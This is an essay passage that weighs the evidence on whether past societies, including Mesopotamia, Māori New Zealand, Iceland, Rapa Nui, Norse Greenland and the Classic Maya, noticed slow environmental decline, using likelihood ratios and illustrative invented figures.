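A change in diet or crops is the weakest evidence that people noticed a decline. People who recognise a decline look for substitutes, but so do people who are using whatever they can get that month. Rapanui cooks who ran out of wood could burn grass without knowing that a forest had once covered the island, and the Greenland Norse could eat more seal without recognising that their climate had changed.

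Works that took a lot of effort are stronger evidence that people noticed a decline if they address a specific loss. Someone who builds a terrace to hold soil on a cleared slope has at least connected the damage with a cause. But most works also make sense as a response to present conditions, as rock gardens do in a windy field. A Maya priest who performed rites for rain knew that it was dry, but may not have known that each generation had been drier than the last.

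Rules that restrict use are better evidence that people noticed a decline, because people have to give something up now and agree on a reason. But neighbours may limit grazing just to share a pasture fairly, and a chief may forbid others to fell trees because he wants the trees for himself.

The strongest evidence is a statement in which people name the loss and compare the present with the past. For example, a farmer who complains of salt on her field and adds that the field grew wheat in her grandfather's time has noticed a trend, not just a current problem.

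### How much more a rule counts than a new crop

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if people noticed the trend / chance of the evidence if they only adjusted day by day

The chances in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Evidence | If people noticed | If they only adjusted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
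| A change of crop | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Costly works against a specific loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A rule that restricts use | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 |
| A rule whose wording names the loss | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 |

Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts at 50 per cent would move to 56 per cent on learning of the crop change, and to 97 per cent on learning of the rule that names the loss. It would take 14 independent crop changes to match that one rule. Such changes are seldom independent, since a single shortage can change fuel, food and tools at once. Several of the ten signs of trouble that Flenley, Butler and Bahn list for Rapa Nui follow from the same loss of wood, so the list is weaker evidence of awareness than ten independent signs would be.

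The 0.01 matters most. If the chance of finding the same words when nobody had noticed at the time were 0.1 instead, perhaps because a later storyteller added them, the ratio would drop from 30 to 3.

### Plato on the hills of Attica

In Plato's *Critias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BCE, a speaker describes how the land around Athens had lost its soil and woods. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he compares what remains to "the skeleton of a sick man". He says that mountains that now feed only bees once grew trees big enough to roof the largest houses. Using the old roof timbers as evidence of the lost woods helps keep the baseline from shifting.

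In this passage, Plato's speaker describes the loss and compares it with the past, which is the strongest kind of evidence that somebody noticed. But he is comparing Attica with an imaginary Athens 9,000 years earlier, in the same story that describes Atlantis. He blames floods for the loss of soil and says that a single night of rain, accompanied by earthquakes, stripped the Acropolis to bare rock. Only his remark about the timbers refers to anything recent.

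These hills were already bare by the time Plato described the loss of their soil, and the passage offers no remedy. Anyone who believed that ancient floods had carried off the soil would have had little reason to graze fewer goats. Athens by then imported much of its grain, so the city could survive even if people noticed the damage too late.

### Salt in Mesopotamian fields

Irrigation water contains a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. Where drainage is poor, more salt rises from the groundwater. Jacobsen and Adams (1958), in *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture*, argued that this process helped break up the early civilisations of what is now southern Iraq.

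Altaweel's *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia* gives the main figures from the clay tablets. At Lagash, grain yields fell from 2,537 litres per hectare in about 2400 BCE to 1,460 in about 2100 BCE. Barley, which tolerates salt better than wheat, rose from 80 per cent of the crop in about 2350 BCE to almost 98 per cent three centuries later.

The crop change could have happened without anyone noticing a trend. If yields fell steadily, they dropped by about 4.5 per cent per 25-year generation, which a farmer would have struggled to distinguish from a few bad harvests. An official with access to old tablets could have made the same comparison as modern scholars, but the figures do not show that any official did.

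Farmers certainly knew about the salt. The Akkadian word *idranu* probably meant the salty crust that forms on fields, according to *Salz, Versalzung*, the entry on salt in the encyclopedia Reallexikon der Assyriologie. But farmers could have used such a word for thousands of years without knowing that the problem was getting worse.

Altaweel assumes that people who had farmed the plain for so long must have understood salinization and tried to limit it. Texts suggest that they left fields fallow and let water wash the salt deeper into the soil. Fallowing also restores fertility, so it is only moderate evidence that they were trying to limit salt.

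Scholars disagree about how well these methods worked. According to Altaweel's summary, Powell (1985) argued in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* that they may have kept salt from becoming a serious problem. Artzy and Hillel (1988) replied in *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization* that salinization was "practically uncontrollable" in ancient conditions. The timing of the farming year supports them to some extent. The rivers were saltiest at sowing time in late autumn, when germinating barley was most sensitive to both salt and drought, so a farmer could harm the seedlings with either too much water or too little.

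Altaweel's simulations suggest that fallowing and leaching could keep fields productive, but that salt may eventually have become a major constraint. The farmers probably knew about salt early enough to act, and this knowledge helped for a time. If Artzy and Hillel are right, yields would have fallen even with everyone aware of the trend, so falling yields do not show that people failed to notice it.

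### Sayings about the moa

Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1280 and hunted the moa, nine species of flightless birds, some much larger than an ostrich. By around 1400 to 1450, so few were left that they were functionally extinct. Wehi, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis*, studied 657 Māori sayings that mention animals. About 30 concern moa, and several use the bird to stand for extinction, such as *mate ā-moa*, "dead as the moa".

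Wehi and colleagues date the oldest of the extinction sayings to between 1500 and 1650, at least 50 years after the moa had effectively gone. They give an earlier date to a saying that compares a greedy person to the stomach of a moa. Māori had no writing before Europeans came, so Tom Roa, a linguist and co-author, dated each saying by its grammar, vocabulary and references to known people and events.

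In a blind test, Roa correctly sorted 81 per cent of 200 sentences into those from speakers born around the 1870s and those from television interviews in 2015. This was much easier than dating the sayings, because the sentences had about 15 to 50 words, whereas the typical saying has eight, and Roa had to choose between two periods instead of five. There is no known Māori text from 1500 to check his dates against, so they are informed judgements.

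The archaeologist Atholl Anderson suggests that nineteenth-century scientists' excitement over moa bones may have led people to record sayings about the bird, or even prompted the sayings. Wehi and colleagues answer that he looked mainly at stories and overlooked songs and proverbs. Governor George Grey also reported that all Māori knew the word *moa*. However, almost all the moa sayings from after 1800 compare the bird's fate with the feared extinction of the Māori themselves, so they are better evidence about the nineteenth century than about the fifteenth.

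At most, the older sayings show that people knew the moa had disappeared, not that hunters had seen the birds becoming scarcer while there was still time to spare them. None of the 657 sayings sets out a specific rule for managing animals, although Māori did have such rules, including for the harvest of sooty shearwaters, a seabird. Sayings about causes become more common between 1500 and 1800, so people may have learned from the loss of the moa to be more careful with other species, but the sayings do not prove it.

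### Sheep quotas in Iceland

Iceland has lost at least 40 per cent of its topsoil since Norse settlers arrived with their livestock in the ninth century. Dugmore et al. call the erosion "a slowly unfolding catastrophe". In *Crossing the thresholds*, Simpson, Dugmore and colleagues (2001) compared the country's old laws with the history of one southern district and found that Icelanders nevertheless had rules against overgrazing for much of the time since settlement.

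*Grágás*, a law collection from the mid-thirteenth century that probably preserves older rules, allowed any farmer with a share in a mountain pasture to demand an independent assessment. The assessors had to work out how many sheep could graze there without reducing the average weight of the flock. They set a quota for each farm according to its value, and a farmer who exceeded it could face a heavy fine. A new code in 1281 made few changes to these rules and remained the legal framework into the twentieth century.

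Simpson and colleagues conclude that there was enough fodder for the sheep. They used livestock numbers from a survey of 1703 to 1714, which imply that the district's animals needed 3.93 million kilograms of dry plant matter each summer. They estimate that the pastures above 400 metres could supply 4.83 million kilograms in about 1000, but only 1.9 million in 1550 and 0.77 million in 1750. By then farmers also had to graze former woodland and the wet meadows that provided winter hay. Their conclusion assumes that medieval herds were no larger than those of the 1700s.

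They instead blame grazing at the wrong time of year and a lack of shepherding. By 1550 the upland grass grew only from May to August, but the law did not require farmers to bring their sheep down until September. *Modeling Historic Rangeland Management and Grazing Pressures in Landscapes of Settlement* studied another Icelandic district and also found that grazing did not inevitably ruin the land.

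The quotas show that Icelanders worried about overgrazing early on. Simpson and colleagues go further and conclude that graziers were well aware of land degradation. But the assessors had to monitor the sheep's weight, and sheep can stay fat while the soil erodes. They also judged the pasture as they found it. If it had shrunk, they could set a lower quota without asking how large it had been a century earlier. Icelanders could therefore have obeyed the law while their idea of normal pasture shifted.

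Simpson and colleagues suggest that a run of mild years may have stopped graziers from seeing the environmental change and given them a false sense of security. This is close to Diamond's argument about noisy trends. They also report that in 1695 tenants with insecure, yearly leases worked 96 per cent of farms. A tenant who might have to leave next year had little reason to save the soil, even if he saw it disappearing. The quotas may have slowed the damage but did not prevent it.

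### Who has to notice

"People noticed" can mean that someone noticed, that those in power noticed, or that the decline was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew of it, knew that the others knew, and so on. Suppose that each of ten clans independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a decline. At least one is almost certain to recognise it, but the chance that all ten do is 11 per cent. Even if all ten do, a clan that is unsure what its neighbours believe may not trust them to keep to a limit.

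| Case | Someone knew | Those in power knew | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attica | Yes, Plato | Not shown | Not shown |
| Southern Mesopotamia | Yes, about salt | Probably about salt; not shown for the long fall in yields | Probably about salt |
| Moa | Yes | Very likely | Yes, but perhaps only after the birds had gone |
| Iceland | Yes, about overgrazing | Yes, about overgrazing | Probably about overgrazing; not shown for the long loss of soil |
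| Rapa Nui | Yes, about poor growing conditions | Not shown | Not shown |

A proverb is unusually good evidence of common knowledge, because nobody would say "dead as the moa" without expecting listeners to know that the moa had died out. A public law is nearly as good, since any farmer with a share in the pasture could invoke it. Plato's dialogue and harvest tablets are weaker evidence, because the dialogue shows only what one writer thought and few people could read the tablets.

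### What silence on Rapa Nui can show

Archaeologists have found no clear trace of a rule that protected palms on Rapa Nui. Such a rule would leave little for them to find, so any record of it would have to come from oral tradition or the island's script.

Routledge recorded traditions on the island in 1914 and Métraux in the 1930s, long after the slave raids and smallpox. Someone aged 70 in 1914 would have been about 18 when the raids began, so Routledge could have met people who had learned the old stories before the raids. But most of the forest had disappeared some ten generations before those people were born.

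Flenley and his co-authors cite legends of war and famine, but none about lost palms. The famine stories may reflect the hunger of the 1860s. Even if they date from an earlier famine, they would not show that people connected it with the loss of the palms.

Silence about the palms is also weak evidence that nobody noticed their loss. With the invented chances above, the absence of a rule that names the loss has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.71, which lowers the probability that people noticed from 50 to 41 per cent. This assumes that a record of any such rule would have survived. If only one in ten such rules left a record, the ratio would be 0.97 / 0.999, and the probability would barely change.

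New Zealand shows how easily such knowledge disappears. Māori names survive for the moa and the giant eagle that preyed on them, but not for any other bird that died out before Europeans came, even though some of the geese and adzebills weighed more than 15 kilograms. The people who hunted these birds must have had names for them, which their descendants lost without a population crash like the one on Rapa Nui.

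The forgotten names are also an example of a shifting baseline, since people cannot notice the absence of a bird they have never heard of. But later generations can forget a loss that everyone noticed at the time. Even if the Rapanui of 1850 had forgotten the palms, the clans of 1500 may have watched them disappear and argued about what to do.

Visible reminders may help explain what a tradition preserves. The Rapanui still said that the statues had walked, and anyone could see the statues lying beside the old roads. The palms left nothing as conspicuous. If DiNapoli and his colleagues are right that palms had never been an important food, the Rapanui may also have had less reason to tell stories about them.

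The tablets written in the island's script, *rongorongo*, could contain something about the forest, but their content is largely unknown. Even if scholars learned to read them, they might find prayers and genealogies with no mention of the forest, just as the Maya inscriptions contain no mention of the weather.

A tradition about the lost forest would be most informative if someone wrote it down before Flenley published his pollen studies in the 1980s, because later storytellers could have learned about the palms from scientists. Routledge's and Métraux's records predate those studies. If either contained a story of chiefs who forbade people to fell palms, or of old people who mourned their loss, it would be better evidence of awareness than rock gardens, however many there are.

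## Norse Greenland: what the settlers noticed and did

Greenland has some kinds of evidence that Rapa Nui lacks. A few medieval documents describe the Norse colony, and its churchyards hold the bones of people who lived at different stages of its history.

### Diamond's account

In *Collapse*, Diamond gives five causes for the end of Norse Greenland. The settlers damaged their land by cutting scrub, stripping turf and overgrazing. The climate grew colder, trade with Norway dwindled, and the Inuit became enemies. Finally, the Norse clung to European ways. They kept cows, built expensive churches, and never learned to hunt seals through the ice as the Inuit did.

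Only the cooling raises much doubt about whether the Norse noticed it, and Diamond's claim that they had trouble recognising it takes up part of one sentence. He attributes their failure to change mainly to their values and the power of their elite. Chiefs and clergy wanted church bells and other luxuries from Europe, and they could block changes that threatened their position. They also owned the best farms, so Diamond thinks they would have been the last to starve.

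He also claims that the Norse would not eat fish, and guesses that a taboo took hold early, perhaps after the colony's founder, Erik the Red, fell ill from eating some. Fish bones are very rare at Norse farms in Greenland, even where archaeologists sieved the soil for them. Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues (2012), in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland*, offer a more practical explanation. Migrating seals arrived in spring, when winter stores were running low, and sea ice made winter fishing harder than in Iceland. The settlers switched from cod to seal almost at once, so the lack of fish bones does not show that they failed to respond to a later decline.

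The Norse Greenlanders may have caught and eaten fish. Their pigs lived on seafood, probably fish and seal waste.

### From farm food to seal

The settlers did change their diet. Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier (2012), in *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450*, used carbon and nitrogen measurements from the bones of 80 people. They conclude that the first generations got 15 to 50 per cent of their protein from the sea, and the last generations 50 to 80 per cent.

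Their carbon scale runs from −19.2 for someone who ate only land protein to −13.4 for someone who ate only marine protein, so

marine share = (carbon value + 19.2) / 5.8

A woman in her early twenties, buried at Sandnes in the Western Settlement in the late 1300s, has a value of −14.1, which gives a marine share of 88 per cent. The table applies the formula to the 57 people in the paper's list of radiocarbon-dated skeletons.

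| Approximate date of death | Skeletons | Average marine share of protein |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1160 | 11 | 23% |
| 1160–1300 | 23 | 40% |
| After 1300 | 23 | 61% |

Nearly half of the latest skeletons come from two southern farms where people seem to have eaten a lot of seafood all along. But without those skeletons, the average for the latest group is still 60 per cent. Some of the earliest people may have grown up in Iceland, which would make the average for the earliest group a less reliable guide to what people ate in Greenland.

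Animal bones also suggest that the settlers came to eat more food from the sea. At an inland farm in the Western Settlement, sea animals made up 29 per cent of the bones in the earliest layers and 44 per cent in the last. Farmers on smaller holdings also replaced cattle with sheep and goats, which need less fodder. Yet Arneborg and colleagues found no change in how people fed their livestock. Even when hay was short, the Norse apparently did not give their animals fish or seal scraps, although Icelanders later did.

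The bones are also evidence against the idea that the elite escaped the change in diet. Diets differed most before 1300 and became more alike afterwards, although the choice of which skeletons to test may explain part of this. If the chiefs had kept eating beef and cheese while everyone else lived on seal, the gap should have widened.

A change in diet is weak evidence that people recognised a long decline. Ívar Bárðarson, a Norwegian priest, gives more informative evidence in his fourteenth-century report on the colony. He says that on one island in the Eastern Settlement, people could hunt reindeer only with the bishop's permission. Arneborg and colleagues assume that the herd was small, in which case somebody saw that it could run out. But the bishop may also have restricted hunting to keep the venison for himself.

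### How the seal hunt replaced one risk with another

Dugmore and colleagues argue that the Norse adapted well to a worsening climate, and that this very success exposed them to other dangers:

1. A poor summer or a long winter left farmers short of hay, so they slaughtered animals. Rebuilding a herd took three to five years, and after several bad years close together a small farm might have too few animals left to breed from.
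2. The Norse had no stores of grain or dried fish to fall back on. They could easily have wiped out the reindeer and local harbour seals by hunting more of them. Only the huge herds of migrating harp and hooded seals could supply much more food.
3. These seals passed the outer coast in spring. Catching them in large numbers took most of the settlement's boats and able-bodied crew at the same time.
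4. Crews then had to carry the meat a long way through drifting ice to farms at the heads of the fjords. The more seal people ate, the more trips they had to make.
5. A storm or a raid could now destroy boats, hunters and the year's main food supply together. Storms became more frequent, especially after 1425, and the Inuit were moving into the outer fjords where the Norse hunted.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a settlement normally produces 100 units of food a year and needs at least 50 to survive. A bad summer halves the farms' output, and a failed hunt brings in no seals.

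| | Farms 60, seals 40 | Farms 20, seals 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summer | 70 | 90 |
| Failed hunt | 60 | 20 |
| Both in the same year | 30 | 10 |

A settlement that relies on seals copes better with bad summers but starves whenever the hunt fails. If one summer in five is bad and one hunt in fifty fails, independently of each other, a settlement that starves only when both happen in the same year has a 1 in 250 chance of starving each year. For one that starves whenever the hunt fails, the chance is 1 in 50. Over a century, the chance of starving at least once rises from 33 to 87 per cent.

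Icelandic annals give some evidence of how much a single loss could harm the colony. They record that in 1379 the *Skrælings*, the Norse name for the Inuit, killed 18 Greenlanders and enslaved two boys. Dugmore and colleagues think this may have deprived the colony of three or four boats and up to 5 per cent of its active hunters. But nobody has found evidence that a disaster at sea ended the Eastern Settlement, so the argument explains why the colony was fragile but not what finally happened to it.

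The Norse could have reduced the risk by learning to catch ringed seals at their breathing holes in winter, as the Inuit did. Dugmore and colleagues suggest the solidarity that made the Norse communal hunt work also made it harder for them to learn from heathen rivals. They keep part of Diamond's argument about values but apply it to a society that had already changed a great deal.

### Ivory, Norway and Iceland

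The colony paid for its imports largely with walrus ivory. Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, compared DNA from 31 pieces of traded walrus with 100 samples from known hunting grounds. Before about 1120, most of the ivory came from Iceland, East Greenland or the stock nearest the settlements. Later, much of it came from the High Arctic. They traced 14 of the 31 pieces to the North Water Polynya, an area of open water between north-west Greenland and Canada.

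A large ship could reach the nearer grounds at Disko Bay in 6 to 10 days, but needed about 30 to reach the polynya. With two to four weeks of hunting and 15 days to sail home, the polynya trip lasted 59 to 73 days, in a season of at most ten weeks. If the 18 men lost were 5 per cent of the hunters, there were about 360 hunters in all. A crew of 15 to 40 would then have been 4 to 11 per cent of them, away for the whole summer, including the hay harvest.

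Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues cannot tell whether the Norse killed all these walruses or bought some of the ivory from Arctic peoples. The longer journeys also don't prove that hunters had emptied the nearer grounds, since some later ivory still came from there and European demand was growing. But crews must have noticed that a journey was three or more times as long, so if walruses were becoming scarce close to home, the hunters knew it.

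Ivory exports peaked around 1250. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* notes that no European finds of walrus skull fronts, the form in which tusks usually travelled, are known from the fifteenth century. Greenland may have lost a market for sealskin earlier. *Hiding in plain sight*, a 2025 study of medieval bookbindings, dates the end of sealskin bindings at Clairvaux Abbey in France and its daughter houses to around 1280, although those skins may not have come from Greenland.

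Plague reached Norway in 1349, and regular shipping to Greenland stopped after the 1370s. From about 1400 the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, controlled Norway's North Atlantic trade. Its merchants wanted fish and fish oil in bulk, which Greenland did not export. Dugmore, Keller and McGovern (2007) suggested in *Norse Greenland Settlement* that economic factors may have been "crucial if not dominant" in the colony's end.

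An epidemic in 1402–1404 killed as much as half of Iceland's population. The archaeologist Kevin Smith suggests in Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds* that the empty farms may have tempted Greenlanders to move there, because Iceland's land suited their farming far better than Greenland's.

### A drier climate and a rising sea

Diamond's claim about cooling may be wrong for the larger Eastern Settlement. In 2022 Boyang Zhao and colleagues published a climate record from a lake beside a former farm there. They estimated temperature from fats that lake bacteria produce, and dryness from the heavy hydrogen in leaf wax. Zhao (2023), in *Drought may have prompted the Vikings' departure from Greenland*, reports no long-term cooling during the Norse period and no unusual cold in the fifteenth century. But the area gradually became drier, and the drought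 was at its worst in the sixteenth century, after the Norse had gone.

Less rain would have meant less hay. A drought in 2008 halved southern Greenland's hay harvest, but farmers today can import fodder and the Norse could not.

Not everyone is persuaded by the result. Smith points out that other records from Greenland do show cooling. Eos' *Evidence of Drought Provides Clues to a Viking Mystery* quotes the climate scientist Yarrow Axford, who would be surprised if temperature trends varied so much from place to place. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson told Live Science that Zhao's team had not shown that the drying was severe enough to hurt farming. He sees no sign of a food crisis, since the Norse "still had plenty of food in the pantry". That may be true of the Eastern Settlement, but his 2012 paper with Dugmore suggests that the Western Settlement probably ran out of food late one winter.

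Zhao takes irrigation channels as evidence that farmers tried to adapt to the drying. The channels show that somebody knew the fields needed water. But settlers also irrigated elsewhere in the North Atlantic, so only reliable dates for the channels could show whether Greenlanders dug more of them as the climate became drier.

Meanwhile, the sea was rising because the southern ice sheet was growing. The ice sheet's weight pushed the land down and its gravity pulled seawater towards the coast. In *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023), Marisa Borreggine and colleagues used a model to estimate that the sea rose by up to 3.3 metres during the Norse period, flooding about 204 square kilometres and pushing the shoreline back hundreds of metres in places.

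This estimate comes from a model, though archaeologists have independent evidence that the sea destroyed pastures and boathouses. It is also hard to reconcile with Zhao's lake record, because ice sheets grow when the climate becomes colder or snowier, and the record shows neither change. The ice sheet may have responded to conditions far from the farms, or one of the two reconstructions may be inaccurate.

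### Did they leave or die?

The last written record of life in the colony concerns a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408. The couple, Þorsteinn Óláfsson and Sigríðr Bjarnardóttir, later left Greenland, as the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức notes in *Bí ẩn về những người Viking cuối cùng sống giữa băng giá*. The last known voyage between Greenland and Norway was around 1420. Some people could therefore still leave in the early fifteenth century, but one couple's departure is not evidence of what most settlers did over the next 30 years.

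Diamond thinks many people starved. His best evidence comes from the Western Settlement, where the last layers of rubbish include butchered hunting dogs and the feet of cattle. He guesses that in the Eastern Settlement, hungry people from poorer farms overran the bishop's farm at Gardar. In *Questioning Collapse*, the archaeologist Joel Berglund doubts that the society failed and argues that its people left in an orderly way.

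Excavators found part of a young man's skull in the passage of a farmhouse in the Eastern Settlement. Radiocarbon dating places him at about 1275, nearly two centuries before the settlement ended, so he was not one of the last inhabitants, with nobody left to bury him.

No document mentions the arrival of a large group of Greenlanders, which is an objection to Berglund's view, but emigration to Iceland could easily have left no such record. Iceland had 10 to 15 times as many people as Greenland, so if the epidemic killed half the Icelanders, the dead outnumbered all the Greenlanders by at least five to one. A few families arriving each year could have taken over empty farms without attracting much attention.

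Some settlers may also have left while others died during the same decline. If the Eastern Settlement had 2,000 people and lost 2 per cent of them a year to emigration, 40 people would leave in the first year, no more than a few shiploads, but the population would halve in 34 years. Young adults would probably leave first, and the seal hunt depended on them. Those who stayed might then have had too few hunting crews to feed themselves.

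*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* supports part of this argument with a model of how populations lose skills. In the model, a small community of specialists can fail once it loses contact with the larger population it came from. Norse Greenland is one possible example, but the model does not establish whether this happened there.

Bones from new sites could help explain how the colony ended. In October 2026, forskning.no's *Norrøn kirkeruin funnet på Grønland* reported that a skeleton had revealed a previously unknown Norse church near Erik the Red's home. *Rubbish Reveals Daily Life in Medieval Greenland* (2026) describes how microbial traces in rubbish heaps provide new details about farming and livestock. Neither find settles the question, and *Assessing the consequences of recent climate change on World Heritage sites* warns that organic remains are decaying as southern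 Greenland becomes warmer and drier.

### What the Norse could have missed

The drying is the best candidate for a climate trend that nobody noticed, because it was slow and rainfall varies from year to year. A farmer could water a dry field without knowing that her grandparents had needed to water less often. Temperature is a worse candidate. Dugmore and colleagues think the swings between warm and cold in the early fourteenth century far exceeded anything the Norse had known. Such swings could have hidden a cooling trend, but people would certainly have noticed the swings themselves.

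The sea rose by at most about 7 millimetres a year on average, or 18 centimetres in a 25-year generation. The tides would have hidden that rise from anyone who looked only at the water, but a family whose grandfather's boathouse now flooded at high tide had a fixed point for comparison.

The settlers expected regular visits from Norway, so they would have noticed within a few years that the ships had stopped coming. They could do little to bring them back.

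Creeping normality fits the change in diet better. The average marine share of the diet rose by about 3 percentage points per generation, much less than the difference between households. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* describes small changes to diet, tools, clothing and fields that had no visible effect on the settlers' identity as Scandinavian farmers. They could have kept thinking of themselves as farmers who also hunted seals long after most of their protein came from the sea.

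The growing danger would have been even harder to see, because each step that increased it also provided food. In the invented example, where one hunt in fifty fails, an old hunter who remembers 40 annual hunts has a 45 per cent chance of never having seen one fail. Such a hunter would have had good reason to call the seals reliable, but he would have learned almost nothing from experience about the harm one failed hunt could now do.

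## The Classic Maya: drought, forest and signs of awareness

Southern Greenland dried slowly enough for farmers to miss the change. The Maya lowlands also became drier, but the rain there sometimes failed for years at a time, which farmers must have noticed. People may still have missed the longer trends in climate, forest and soil behind the droughts.

### Diamond's charge against the kings

In *Collapse*, Diamond describes a chain of causes. The Maya population outgrew its land, so farmers cleared hillsides and the soil washed away. Cities fought more often over what was left. When drought struck, the land was already full, so people had nowhere better to go. Kings and nobles did nothing about these problems because they were busy fighting wars, building monuments, enriching themselves and taking enough food from the farmers to support it all.

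Diamond's main charge is therefore about the rulers' incentives. He makes a side point in a later chapter that the Maya had trouble recognising gradual drying, but it fits poorly with the rest of his account. He wonders why the kings failed to recognise and solve problems that seem obvious to him, but a drying trend spread over generations would not have been obvious to anyone.

Diamond's most detailed example is Copán, a city in what is now western Honduras. In a passage that Proyect (2005) quotes in a critical blog post, he writes that people moved onto the hill slopes around 650 and farmed them for only about a century. At the peak, 41 per cent of the population lived in the hills. Diamond thinks erosion drove them back down, because soil from the slopes buried the foundations of buildings on the valley floor.

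Farmers who gave up a hillside after four generations had presumably noticed that it no longer fed them, and they could notice this without knowing how good their great-grandparents' harvests had been. But each family that moved back to the valley solved its own problem by adding to the crowding there, which is closer to a coordination failure than to a failure to notice the decline.

### Rain recorded in gypsum and stalagmites

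Lake Chichancanab, in Yucatán, contains a lot of dissolved calcium and sulphate. In a drought, evaporation concentrates them until gypsum crystals form, trapping some of the lake water. Water with heavier forms of oxygen and hydrogen evaporates less readily, so a larger share of these forms in the crystals is a sign of drought, as the University of Cambridge explains. Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of drought during the collapse of the classic Maya civilization*, used the trapped water to estimate that annual rainfall fell by 41 to 54 per cent, and by up to 70 per cent in the worst periods.

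Gypsum indicates the size of a drought more reliably than its date, because the ages of the lake mud are uncertain. Stalagmites are easier to date. They grow from dripping water, and in this region the oxygen in their layers is heavier when less rain has fallen. A stalagmite record from Yok Balum cave in Belize, published by Douglas Kennett and colleagues in 2012, shows unusually wet conditions between about 440 and 660, a drying trend from 660 to 1000, and a long drought after 1020. This record is the best evidence for the slow drying that Diamond thinks the Maya failed to recognise.

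James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, separated wet seasons from dry ones. Their stalagmite grew in a cave under only seven metres of rock, so rain reached it within about a month. It grew roughly a millimetre a year, and the team took about 12 samples from each yearly layer. They counted a wet season as a drought if its oxygen value was more than one standard deviation to the dry side of the wet-season average, and looked for runs of at least three such years.

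The team found eight of these droughts between 871 and 1021. One began around 894 and lasted four years, then after one wet year came another five dry years. The longest drought lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest in local records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. The team can count the years in each drought almost exactly, but all the calendar dates could be wrong by up to six years.

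If dry years had occurred at random, about 16 per cent of years would have passed the threshold, and a run of three or more would have started about once every 300 years. Eight runs in 150 years is far too many to have occurred by chance, so the dry years must have come in clusters.

The record has two limits here. It begins in 871, about 50 years after Copán's last dated monument, when many other southern cities were already in decline. It also compares each year with the stalagmite's own average, so the count of droughts would not show whether the whole period was drier than earlier centuries.

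### Why people feel a drought but not a trend

A failed wet season affects everyone within months. James and colleagues cite research suggesting that in a multi-year drought maize, beans and squash all fail, and the number of edible plant species available falls by 89 per cent. They also report estimates that famines after droughts in colonial Yucatán killed 20 to 50 per cent of the Maya there, with the worst losses after two droughts between 1648 and 1653. Survivors of such a famine would have known that something was wrong without comparing conditions over a longer period.

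A three-year drought is obvious by the second failed harvest, but a gradual decline in rainfall is much harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average rainfall falls by 40 per cent in a straight line between 660 and 1000, while individual years vary by about 20 per cent of the original average. By the formula used for Diamond's warming climate, someone with a rain gauge would need about 110 years of readings for even a one-in-two chance of detecting the change.

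The droughts recorded in the stalagmite also weaken Diamond's suggestion that the Maya had forgotten drought could return. A 50-year-old in northern Yucatán at the start of the 13-year drought would have been about 15 when the droughts of the 890s began, and would not have needed an inscription to remember them.

But people who remember every drought may still not realise that droughts have become more common. Suppose that multi-year droughts used to come once in 40 years on average and now come once in 20, which is close to the rate that James and colleagues found. Someone with 40 years of memory would have a 59 per cent chance of remembering at least two droughts at the new rate and a 26 per cent chance at the old one, so remembering two is weak evidence of a change. People could have come to regard a famine every 20 years as normal, which would be a case of creeping normality, but there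 is no direct evidence that they did.

The timing of the rains may have changed in a similar way. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, another study of Yok Balum cave, finds that the wet season became much less predictable between 700 and 800, alongside severe drought. Farmers who planted just before the rains would have suffered each time the rains came late. They would have had to compare the rains across decades to know that late rains had become more common.

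### The same droughts at Uxmal and Chichén Itzá

Uxmal stood in the Puuc hills of northern Yucatán, where people had no natural wells within reach and depended on reservoirs and cisterns. Its dated inscriptions run from 895 to 907, and the last one anywhere in the Puuc is from 910. James and colleagues link the end of the inscriptions to three droughts between 893 and 916.

That link is plausible but weakly supported. By the team's dates, droughts took up more than half of those 23 years, so a monument from the period was likely to date from a drought or close to one. The last inscription comes two years before the third drought, a gap smaller than the dating error. If the dates are right, Uxmal's rulers also put up inscribed monuments during the first two droughts. That would fit Diamond's picture of kings who kept competing through a crisis, although the rulers may also have hoped that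 ceremony would bring rain.

The older district of Chichén Itzá, about 94 kilometres east of the cave, declined during the same droughts, but the city recovered and flourished into the late 900s. James and colleagues suggest that it survived partly because it collected tribute from a large area and could perhaps trade for maize. Luck may also have helped. There were only three multi-year droughts between 942 and 1022, all more than ten years apart, so Chichén Itzá recovered in easier conditions than Uxmal had faced. The city declined in the early to mid-1000s, during the long drought in the Belize record.

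### Copán's forest may have been growing back

Copán used to be the leading example of a Maya city that destroyed its forest. In *Investigando el colapso maya y período Postclásico en Río Amarillo, Copán, Honduras* (2013), McNeil, Barrios and colleagues recount the older argument, citing Diamond among others. In that account, the growing city spread over its best fields, so farmers rested their land for shorter periods and cleared the slopes. Two archaeologists inferred in 1988 that by 800 no pines were left in the western part of the valley.

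Cameron McNeil and colleagues challenged this in 2010 with a sediment core from Petapilla, a pond 4.5 kilometres from Copán's royal centre. The core goes back about 3,000 years.

| Approximate date | Pollen from herbs | Pollen from trees |
|---|---|---|
| 900 BCE | 90% | 10% at most |
| 400 CE | 65% | 35% at most |
| 780–980 CE | 40% at most | 60–71% |

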